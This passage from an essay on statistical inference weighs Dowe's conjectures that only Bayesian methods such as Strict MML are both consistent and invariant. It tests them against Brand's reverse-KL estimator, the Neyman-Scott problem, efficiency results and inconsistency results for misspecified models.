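RKL is a challenge to Dowe even without the full theorem. Under the Wallace prior, which Dowe accepts, RKL is both invariant and consistent for the problem he chose. It is therefore a counterexample to his conjecture unless it is one of the "very closely-related Bayesian methods" that the conjecture allows for.

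Brand says that RKL is unrelated to the MML family, and that to his knowledge nobody had used the reverse divergence in this way before. But Dowe had already described the estimate in his chapter. He considers weighted averages of the two divergences, αKL(f, g) + (1 − α)KL(g, f), and explains what it would mean to minimise the posterior average with α = 0, which is RKL. He notes that the estimate is invariant and that α = 1 is the conventional choice, but he does not apply the estimate to the Neyman-Scott problem. So Dowe has some claim to the idea, though he presented it as a method of prediction, which he distinguishes from MML inference.

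A shared basis in coding theory also isn't enough to make RKL a close relative of MML, because MinEKL has the same basis and Dowe treats it as a rival that under-fits. RKL has no codebook, no rounding and no two-part message. If agreeing with the Wallace-Freeman estimate on one problem makes RKL a relative, conditional maximum likelihood should count as one too, since it also agrees with that estimate.

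It is also unclear which methods fall outside the MML family. In *Risk-averse estimation, an axiomatic approach to inference, and Wallace-Freeman without MML*, Brand (2018) derives the Wallace-Freeman estimator from a set of axioms, without coding or approximation. The same axioms select the most probable hypothesis when hypotheses have positive probabilities. The best-known MML estimator can therefore be justified without messages, which makes it harder to exclude a Bayesian method from the family merely because it doesn't use them. The first conjecture is too vague for RKL to refute decisively unless the family is defined independently of which methods turn out to succeed.

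### From the conjectures to Bayesianism

Dowe concludes that, if there is some truth in his conjectures, "inference done properly must inherently be Bayesian". If only Bayesian methods are both consistent and invariant in general, then anyone who thinks it reasonable to demand both properties should be a Bayesian.

RKL does not weaken this argument much, because RKL is Bayesian. If methods other than MML also turn out to succeed, but all of them are Bayesian, the conclusion still holds and MML loses only its special status. Dowe could therefore give up the claim about Strict MML and keep the one about Bayesianism.

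The scale-free prior causes more trouble for Dowe, who writes that the consistency comes from MML's information-theoretic properties and the invariance from the Bayesian priors. Brand changed only the prior, and MML lost its consistency but kept its invariance. So consistency depends on the prior as well as the coding, at least in the Neyman-Scott problem. Conditional maximum likelihood uses no prior, and it is consistent and invariant throughout. A non-Bayesian can therefore reasonably reply to Dowe, using his own example, that being Bayesian introduces a way to fail that the classical remedy avoids.

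Discrete problems pose a difficulty for Dowe even if he counts only methods that work across all problems. Brand and Hendrey report that some non-Bayesian estimators, though not maximum likelihood, are consistent wherever any estimator is. Consistency alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Bayesian methods on discrete problems, and the case for them has to rest on invariance or efficiency.

Dowe's back-up conjecture concerns efficiency, but the latest theoretical work does not support it in ordinary problems. Makalic and Schmidt prove that in regular models with a fixed number of parameters, the errors of the Wallace-Freeman and maximum likelihood estimates have the same limiting distribution when multiplied by √n. The estimates differ by an amount of order 1/n, which may matter in small samples but becomes negligible relative to the errors as n grows. Their theorem does not cover the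 Neyman-Scott problem, but the conditional and Wallace-Freeman estimates coincide there under the Wallace prior.

### When the true model is missing

Grünwald and Langford's inconsistency results, from 2004 and 2007, bear on Dowe's remaining conjectures. They studied rules that assign items to one of two classes, and turned each into a probability model by assuming that it makes mistakes at a constant rate. In their example, some items are easy and others hard, so the assumption is false for every rule. One rule is better than all the others, but the inference methods they studied keep making worse predictions than that rule, however much data the methods receive.

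Dowe's reply that he knew of no such evidence against MML was fair in 2010, but it is weak support for a conjecture. The methods that failed include two-part codes with the same general form as the basic MML message, and Dowe does not explain why MML would avoid the same problem. Brand has shown that Strict MML can be inconsistent even in the easier case, where the true model is available, so Dowe would need a new argument for that case too.
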